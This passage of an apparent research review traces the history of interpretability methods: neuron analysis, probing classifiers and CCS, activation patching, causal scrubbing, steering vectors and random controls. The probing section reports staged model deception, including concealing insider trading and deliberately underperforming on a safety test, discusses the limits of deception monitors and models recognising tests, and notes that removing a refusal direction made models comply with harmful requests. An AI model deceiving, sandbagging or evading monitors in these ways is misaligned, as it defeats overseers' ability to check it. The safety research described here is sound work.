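In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts the results depend on. Safety researchers want to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the critic wants tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass safeguards, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary text might fail on all of these.

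### What a neuron adds

Most earlier work described a neuron by the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at its effect on the model's output. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. They translated these vectors into words with the J-lens, which identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

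One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output in both cases is the name "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. An existing automatic description of the neuron doesn't mention the name.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, its meaning stayed roughly the same in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The J-lens reads concepts that a model could express and may miss contributions that have no obvious name, so the 1% figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are fully understood.

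For safety work, neurons so far look useful but not clearly better than the alternatives. The post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods and required no training.

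Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that pushed a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. In another test, he added two vectors that each produced one task, and their sum produced an unrelated task. Superposition assumes that features add up and that a longer vector means more of the same feature. Hewitt built his vectors to break these assumptions, so they don't show how often a model's own features do. They are still a reason to test a direction at several strengths before naming it, whether it is a neuron or a learned feature.

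### Lessons from the field's own papers

Some of what researchers relearned in 2026 came from their own earlier work. Cammarata traces recursive generalization to a "forgotten subsection" of a 2021 paper he co-wrote about neurons that respond to the same concept in pictures and in text. At the time he had not watched neurons grow during training, but doing so has since become easier.

Arora and colleagues' correction also had a precedent. Elhage and colleagues explained in 2022 that features have a reason to line up with neurons only where the network applies a function such as ReLU to each number separately. An MLP's activations meet this condition, but its output does not. Researchers who compared autoencoders with the output were therefore using the coordinates where the field's own theory gave them the least reason to expect a readable result.

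That mistake was avoidable, and it made autoencoders look more necessary than they were. The rest of the delay is harder to blame on a failure to read earlier work. Tigges and colleagues relied on AI agents that could run experiments on neurons, which nobody had in 2023, and Cammarata attributes part of the improvement to changes in the networks. The question of which unit to study has also become less urgent. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted much of its effort from breaking models down into components to work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

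## Probing classifiers

To use a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as whether a statement is true, and trains a classifier to detect it. Neurons and learned features, by contrast, have to be interpreted after they are found. Language researchers had used probes for about seven years, and had argued at length over what they prove, before safety researchers began using them to look for truth and deception. Those arguments concerned mistakes that a new user could easily repeat.

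### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe takes three steps:

1. Run the model on texts that people have labelled for the property, and save the activations from one layer.
2. Fit a logistic regression to most of the examples, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
3. Measure how often it is right on the remaining examples.

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

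Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (1.5, 0.5) gives a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82 that the property is present. Fitting adjusts w and b to reduce the average −log(probability given to the correct label). This activation contributes 0.2 to that average's total if the property is present and 1.7 if it is absent. The weights also define the probe's direction.

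A high score means that a simple classifier can read the property from that layer. The model itself may not use that information, a possibility that early work on probing largely did not address.

### What the early probes found

Yonatan Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), dates it to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings. In 2016 Allyson Ettinger and colleagues applied it to vectors that represent whole sentences. In 2017 Belinkov and colleagues used it to show that translation models learn parts of speech and word forms without being explicitly taught them.

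The word "probe" also appears in work on images from the same period. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their classifiers to thermometers placed throughout a network. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured. Later layers can put information about the image into a more usable form, but they can't add any, because they compute everything from earlier layers. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains everything in the picture, but which a person couldn't read quickly enough to recognize the lion and escape.

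In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues tested whether a sentence's length, words and word order can be recovered from its vector. They made some vectors with an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time, and others by averaging the words' embeddings. Given a sentence vector and two of the sentence's words, a probe had to determine which came first. It was right up to 91% of the time with the LSTM's vectors and 70% with the averages.

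The second figure is odd, because an average is the same whatever order the words come in. Adi and colleagues suggested that the probe was exploiting the tendency of some English words to come before others. The averages also predicted sentence length better than guessing, even after the team had replaced every word with a random one, because averaging more words tends to give a shorter vector. Both results show that a probe can succeed for a reason that has little to do with what the researcher hoped to find.

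### Untrained networks and random labels

Alain and Bengio noticed that probes worked even on untrained networks. On handwritten digits, passing the images through layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, examined the same effect in language. They probed several trained LSTMs and an untrained one for parts of speech and for a more detailed set of grammatical roles. With all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on grammatical roles. With 1% of the data, the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most common label.

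Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained network preserves the identities of nearby words, so that a probe with enough examples can memorise which labels go with which words. They tested this by training probes to name neighbouring words, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. A high score can therefore reflect what the probe has learned from its labelled data.

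Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this directly. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On ELMo, a 2018 language model, they found:

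| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the nonsense task. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep probes from overfitting, did not reliably help. Measuring selectivity could also change conclusions about the model. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on part-of-speech tagging, but the second was more selective, so the first layer's advantage may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

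*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected that the control task always gives the same label to a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. This makes the task artificially easy and unlike language. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to build such a control for properties of whole sentences, which include most of the properties that matter for safety.

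### Removing what the probe found

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove that property from the model's activations and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

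In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right about 94% of the time. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information left BERT's word predictions as good as before, at 94.2%. Removing parts of speech cut them to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut them only to 90%. Phrase boundaries were present in the activations, but that part of BERT apparently did not use them. (When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries cost about one percentage point.)

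The random control also shows that one result is weak. To remove information about grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions instead lowered it to 12%, so most of the drop was not specific to grammatical relations.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that removal tests can also fail, because a probe may rely on features that merely accompany the concept, and removing its direction then removes the wrong features. Other interventions gave more favourable results. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, which made the model better at matching verbs to their subjects.

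By 2021, Belinkov had explained in one short review that a probe needs a lower and an upper bound for comparison, a control for memorisation, and an intervention if the claim is about what information the model uses. He did not expect every study to do all of this.

### Looking for truth without labels

Supervised probes need correct labels, but safety researchers worry about questions whose answers people don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a probe that doesn't need labels. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairs a yes-or-no question with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect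 the last word.

The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

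Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten data sets. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also transferred well from one data set to another, which suggests that what it found was not specific to one task.

In a test closer to the safety problem, the researchers began the prompt with absurd wrong answers, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. The unfamiliar prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to give answers it knew were false, since Burns and colleagues report that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. They did not test CCS on models that were actively lying.

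Much of the success came from the paired answers rather than the new loss. Burns and colleagues also tried subtracting one activation in each pair from the other and running principal component analysis on the differences. This scored 70.1%, only about a point less than CCS. A line of algebra helps to explain why. Let a and b be the scores of the two versions along some direction, each with an average of zero. Principal component analysis picks the direction that maximises

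average of (a − b)² = average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of ab

The right-hand side is large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence, and when they have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. An old method therefore rewards nearly the same things as CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of matrix calculation that principal component analysis uses, and got similar accuracy without iterative training.

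### When the probe finds something else

The more serious objection is that other properties also have this structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) give a short proof in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, written as 1 or 0, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero for every such property and can't be used to distinguish truth from the others.

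The proof doesn't show that training will find the wrong property, so the team, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran experiments. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts asking whether a film review was positive. CCS did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of its probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and only the random starting weights determined which probes did so. Principal component analysis also separated the prompts by the added word instead of by whether the review was positive.

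A second experiment is more worrying for safety. The prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. For a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. When the prompt merely implied Alice's views on one topic, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her views for texts on that topic. A probe meant to extract a model's knowledge might instead extract its prediction of what a person believes.

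*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to an implicit assumption in CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired answers, and CCS assumes that knowledge is the next most prominent. The original study also tested CCS only on data sets with equal numbers of each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unequal numbers in the training data can make CCS fail, which is a problem when trying to detect something rare.

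Burns and colleagues call their classifier a probe, but their reference list contains no papers on probing. They still followed some of the older advice on probing by comparing CCS with a labelled upper bound and testing it on new tasks, but they had no random control. Fabien Roger suggested one in 2023, a probe with random weights, and Farquhar and colleagues adopted it.

It is less clear that knowing the literature would have prevented the main error. Hewitt and Liang's control task catches probes that memorise labels, but CCS is trained without labels. The closest precedent is from Adi and colleagues, who replaced words at random to see what else their probe could be using. Someone who had read that paper might have thought of the banana test a year earlier, although a sceptical person could have thought of it without reading the paper.

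### Representation engineering and the dispute over credit

In October 2023 Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed "representation engineering", an approach to reading and controlling concepts such as honesty through a model's activations. In one of their basic procedures, they give a model pairs of contrasting prompts, subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, and run principal component analysis on the differences. The resulting direction can serve as a probe, and adding it to the activations can change the model's behaviour.

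Belinkov publicly welcomed this as important work but complained that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who reprint the complaint, say the missing work included direct precedents and improved baselines.

In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word embeddings by running principal component analysis on ten vector differences, such as "she" minus "he". In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe both to read and to change a model's activations. Zou and colleagues usefully extended these ideas to larger chat models and to concepts that matter for safety, but they also partly renamed existing work. The complaint is about credit and missing comparisons, and it does not show that any particular result was wrong.

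### Probes as alarms

Since 2024, safety researchers have mostly returned to training probes on labeled data. In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For one version, they got the training examples by telling the model to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in other situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety test.

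When the researchers set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. This is strong performance on new kinds of data, but they judged it insufficient as a robust defence.

Their caution is justified when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, then among a million responses the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. For a monitor, the false-alarm rate therefore matters more than overall accuracy. Linguists rarely had to think about this, because every word has a part of speech.

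Probes are attractive mainly because they need little computation. A linear probe uses activations the model has already computed. On a vector of 8,192 numbers, it needs about 8,000 multiplications, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 70 billion to produce that vector. A developer can therefore run a probe on everything and send only suspicious cases to a slower check. In January 2026 Anthropic described a system of this kind for blocking dangerous requests, which refused about 0.05% of production traffic. Google DeepMind reported in the same month that probes trained on short inputs performed poorly on long ones. Its researchers designed new probes to handle long inputs, and Google drew on their findings for the misuse monitors it uses in Gemini.

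A probe used as an alarm only has to go off at the right times, so it can be useful without the causal evidence that Elazar and colleagues wanted. Many recent probes lack that evidence, and Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the same criticism applies to them as to older probes. Lacking it is still risky, because a direction that the model doesn't use may stop tracking the behaviour when circumstances change. Safety researchers have taken up other controls more directly, and Barez and colleagues now teach control tasks and selectivity in their survey.

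Developers can train probes for grammar or dangerous requests on real examples, but they have few natural examples of a model deceiving anyone, so they stage them. A model may recognise that an example is staged, and Anthropic's probe for test awareness suggested that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes did. If the deceptive examples look more artificial than the honest ones, a probe could learn to detect the test instead of the deception, much as CCS learned to detect "Banana".

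An older kind of control can help show whether a probe is detecting more than a confounding feature. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Following Hewitt and Liang, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers could test a deception probe similarly by comparing honest and deceptive answers within equally artificial scenarios, so that detecting a test scenario would not improve the probe's score.

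## Activation patching and steering vectors

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information by replacing an activation and measuring how the output changes. A related technique, steering, adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Patching grew out of a branch of statistics called causal mediation analysis, and steering grew out of arithmetic with word embeddings and work on image generators.

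### Copying an activation from one run to another

Take the prompts "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". A patching experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt and note the probability it gives to "Seattle".
3. Run the second prompt again, but at one layer, on the last word of the landmark's name, overwrite the activation with the saved one. Let the rest of the calculation continue as usual.
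4. Measure how much the probability of "Seattle" has changed.

Suppose this probability is 80% after the first prompt and 2% after the second, and the patch raises the second figure to 41%. The patch has restored (41 − 2) / (80 − 2), or half, of the difference. If a patch at another layer raises the probability only from 2% to 3%, that activation carries little of the relevant information by itself. Repeating the experiment for every layer and word maps where the information travels. The restored shares can add up to more than 100%, because the same information may pass through several layers in turn.

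### Direct and indirect effects

In mediation analysis, a mediator is something through which a cause has part of its effect. The statistician James Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland distinguished direct from indirect effects in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the definitions in 2001. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease.

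Let Y(x, m) be a patient's health given treatment x and an amount m of aspirin. Let m₀ be the aspirin the patient would take without the drug, and m₁ the amount with it. Then:

total effect = Y(drug, m₁) − Y(no drug, m₀)

direct effect = Y(drug, m₀) − Y(no drug, m₀)

indirect effect = Y(no drug, m₁) − Y(no drug, m₀)

The indirect effect is how much a patient's outcome would change if she didn't take the drug but took as much aspirin as she would have with it. No patient can both take and not take a drug, so medical researchers have to estimate these effects from groups of people. A researcher studying a network can run the same input again with one activation changed. In the landmark example, the change of prompt is the treatment and the activation is the mediator. The indirect effect through that activation is 39 percentage points, out of a total effect of 78.

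### First uses on neural language models

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a history and survey of causal methods, reports that by 2019 researchers were switching individual neurons on or off in image generators and translation models. The approach became popular after *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used it to study gender bias.

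In Vig and colleagues' worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it would have had with "man".

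They also tested attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, using sentences in which they changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. An untrained copy of the model did not show this concentration, so it came from training. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because a network's calculations are not linear.

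In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), Atticus Geiger and colleagues used patching to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. "This is a pug" implies "This is a dog", but negation reverses the relation, since "This is not a dog" implies "This is not a pug". A simple algorithm for the task would store the relation between the two words and reverse it if the sentences contain "not". If BERT stores the relation in some activation, replacing that activation with the one from an example with the opposite relation should reverse BERT's answer.

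Probes were little help in finding the right activation, because they could read the relation at 34 of the 36 places the team examined. The team therefore picked the place that looked most promising in a preliminary test and swapped activations there between every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps in all. They found four groups of examples within which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted. The largest group had 98 examples, and a group of more than 20 would almost never arise by chance. But the data set contained roughly 2,600 examples, so the result shows only that BERT behaves like the algorithm on some inputs. The team called the swap an "interchange intervention" and described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

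### How a later paper got the credit

Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for where a model stores a fact. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Space Needle", instead of using a second prompt, and then restored one activation at a time from a run without the noise. They called this causal tracing. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 of those points.

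The team then changed the weights of one middle layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. This editing method, ROME, treats the layer as an associative memory, an idea from 1972. In a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary retraining of a single layer reached 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the team found where the fact was stored.

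Meng and colleagues credited both Pearl and Vig's team in the ROME paper, and Yonatan Belinkov is an author of both that paper and Vig's. They were continuing earlier work, and the misattribution came later. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide attributed activation patching to the ROME paper, an error that Saphra and Wiegreffe correct. The guide also classed patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not ROME, which relies on patching.

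The growing number of names added to the confusion. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) introduces causal tracing through ROME and then explains that it is essentially causal mediation analysis. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues complain that "activation patching" sometimes means an interchange intervention and sometimes almost any change to an activation. Still, anyone who followed ROME's references would have found the earlier work, so the misattribution probably did careful readers little harm.

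### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Geiger's 2020 experiment was an early version of what became causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately summarises a complicated system. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the theory to 2019 proposals by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed its own test of such summaries in *Causal Scrubbing*.

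Both methods can test the same hypothesis. Suppose a network receives two numbers and outputs "true" if either is above 3. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is above 3, activation B represents whether the second is, and a later step combines the results. On the input (1, 2), the network outputs "false".

In causal abstraction, a researcher might copy A from a run on (8, 0), where the first number is above 3. The same change in the algorithm turns its answer to "true", so the network's answer should change too. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should not change the answer. It could copy A from a run on (2, 9), because the first number is still below 3. It also replaces any activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with one from a random input. It works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements together, so one run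 can combine activations from dozens of inputs. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains, where 0% is the performance with randomly shuffled labels.

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. An explanation that combined three claims about the model's attention heads preserved 72% of its performance. The team also tested a popular account of how models continue repeated text, such as predicting B after "A B … A". A simple version of that account preserved only 35% of performance, while a more complicated one preserved 86%. The method therefore exposed gaps in explanations that had seemed convincing.

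A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every step explains nothing, but it passes causal scrubbing because it allows no real replacements. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial examples with known answers. It recognised the true hypotheses and measured how wrong others were, but they also found limitations.

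Redwood Research's article discussed causal tracing but not Vig's or Geiger's work. When a reader mentioned the Stanford research in the comments, someone replied that causal scrubbing was "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. A researcher working on a third method disagreed, listing the differences between the two but concluding that both implemented "fundamentally the same idea". The researcher later acknowledged missing some differences but stood by the main conclusion.

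Geiger and colleagues now describe causal scrubbing within their own theory, but point out that it never intervenes on the proposed algorithm. Causal scrubbing shares its central operation with their method but requires different things of a hypothesis, so it is a variant with its own uses. A comparison in the original article would have shown readers what causal scrubbing added.

One of its authors later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability within months. The author also thought few people had adopted the method partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had since used it with some success on very small models.

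### Steering vectors

The usual recipe for a steering vector starts with two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude requests, and averages the activations for each set at one layer. The difference between the averages is the steering vector:

v = average(polite) − average(rude)

While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activations at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

If the averages are (1.0, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4), then their difference v is (0.8, 0.2). With α = 2, an activation of (0.3, 0.5) becomes (1.9, 0.9), which the later layers then process. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues used such a difference to find a direction for refusal in chat models. Removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

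The idea behind steering vectors resembles a famous 2013 calculation with word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that language researchers had used such methods on older kinds of word vectors before word2vec made them popular. They also say these analogies clearly influenced steering vectors.

Steering vectors also have a precedent in image generators. In 2015 Alec Radford and colleagues took the input vectors that produced pictures of a smiling woman, subtracted those for a woman with a neutral expression, and added those for a neutral man. The generator then produced pictures of a smiling man. Single examples gave unstable results, so they averaged three vectors for each description. Early steering of language models in 2023 often used one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", before averaging over many pairs became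 common.

Vector arithmetic on word embeddings ends by looking up the nearest word, and in image generators it changes the input before the network runs. A steering vector is added partway through a language model's calculation, and it wasn't obvious that the later layers would turn the altered activations into fluent text. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues had changed activations only to help a model match verbs to subjects. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for whole sentences by training a separate vector for each one. The later methods needed only a few prompts and no training, and they worked on broad traits such as sentiment and refusal.

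In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) listed better steering among the practical benefits of causal abstraction, which he helped develop. He added that he did not yet have a success story for interpretability in AI safety.

### Old problems in new experiments

Neuroscientists have long studied damaged brain regions to infer what those regions do, and Geiger and colleagues compare deleting activations to this method. But deletion can be misleading. Suppose an activation is always close to 10, whatever the input, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it. Setting the activation to zero would disrupt the model, even though the activation carries no information about the input, while replacing it with its value on another input would change almost nothing.

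For this reason, Redwood Research prefers to replace activations with those from other inputs, rather than with zeros, averages or noise. It objects that the noise in causal tracing puts the model in states it doesn't normally enter, and that the noise may have no effect on activations much larger than itself. Meng and colleagues report that their results held under several kinds of noise.

Even copying an activation from one input to another reveals only the effects of what differs between them. Both landmark prompts ask for a city, so patching a component that recognises this would seem to have no effect. Mediation analysis makes this limitation explicit because it defines every effect relative to a particular change in treatment.

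Backup components cause a different problem, which is familiar from philosophical debates about causation. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that event B depends causally on event A if B would not have happened without A. But if two people throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the second would have broken it anyway. Similarly, one attention head may supply the answer "Seattle" while another would supply it if the first were removed. Removing the first might then lower the answer's probability only from 80% to 78%.

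Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads of this kind in GPT-2 in 2022. Patching in the opposite direction can reveal the first head's role. If neither head is supplying the answer, as in the Eiffel Tower run, restoring the first one should raise the probability of "Seattle".

Steering vectors have side effects because they contain every average difference between the two sets of prompts. If the polite prompts are also longer, the vector may make the model's answers longer as well as more polite. Researchers found in 2017 that the geometry of word embeddings reflected how common words were as well as what they meant. Tom White had a similar problem with image generators in 2016. Women smiled more often than men in the photographs he used, so his vector for smiling also made faces look more feminine until he balanced the examples. Researchers can balance prompts for length or tone in the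 same way, but only if they notice the difference.

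## Random controls and simple baselines

A sparse autoencoder produces features from any activations, even those of a network that has learned nothing, so sensible-looking features are by themselves weak evidence of what the network has learned. A random control tests this evidence by applying the same method to something with the learning removed. A simple baseline attempts the same task with a simpler method. Researchers were familiar with both comparisons before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model, and had already used a random control to discredit some popular methods for explaining image classifiers.

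### Explaining a scrambled network

A saliency map is meant to explain a particular network, so it should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a trained image classifier. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back towards the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of simpler images and trained smaller networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

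The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, as did a combination of it with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that uses no trained model. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a map can easily conclude that the network relied on the bird.

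Some other methods gave mixed results because they multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Suppose three pixels have brightnesses of 0, 0 and 1, and random gradients of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.5. The products are 0, 0 and 0.5, so the bright pixel still stands out. In the maps these methods produced, the bird stayed visible through several stages of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

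*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that a method that fails a sanity check on some images can pass it on others. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps clearly differed from the ones it produced for a random network.

### Features of a random transformer

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought this test to sparse autoencoders and cited Adebayo and colleagues for it. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on each trained model and on three random versions of it:

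- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same replacement, but with the original word embeddings kept.

The researchers also ran the trained model with a new random vector replacing a word's embedding each time the word appeared, and this was the version they expected to fail.

A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge whether the words marked as activating each feature actually activated it. In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained ones, while the version with fresh random vectors scored near chance.

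The likely reason is that a random network still starts from a consistent vector for each word. An autoencoder can find a feature for a single word in such a network, and that is the easiest kind of feature to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word i. A feature that responds to one word has a spread of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has a spread of 3. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, but not in the random models. The autoencoders had therefore found something different in the trained models that the usual score could not detect.

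### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. They first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from known features. Three types recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth type, TopK, recovered far more of the features.

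This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without recovering the true features. Korznikov and colleagues point out that classical work on dictionary learning also gives good reason to expect it.

They then trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three partly random versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The atoms keep their random directions, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
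- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder keeps its random weights, which determine what activates each feature, and only the atoms learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

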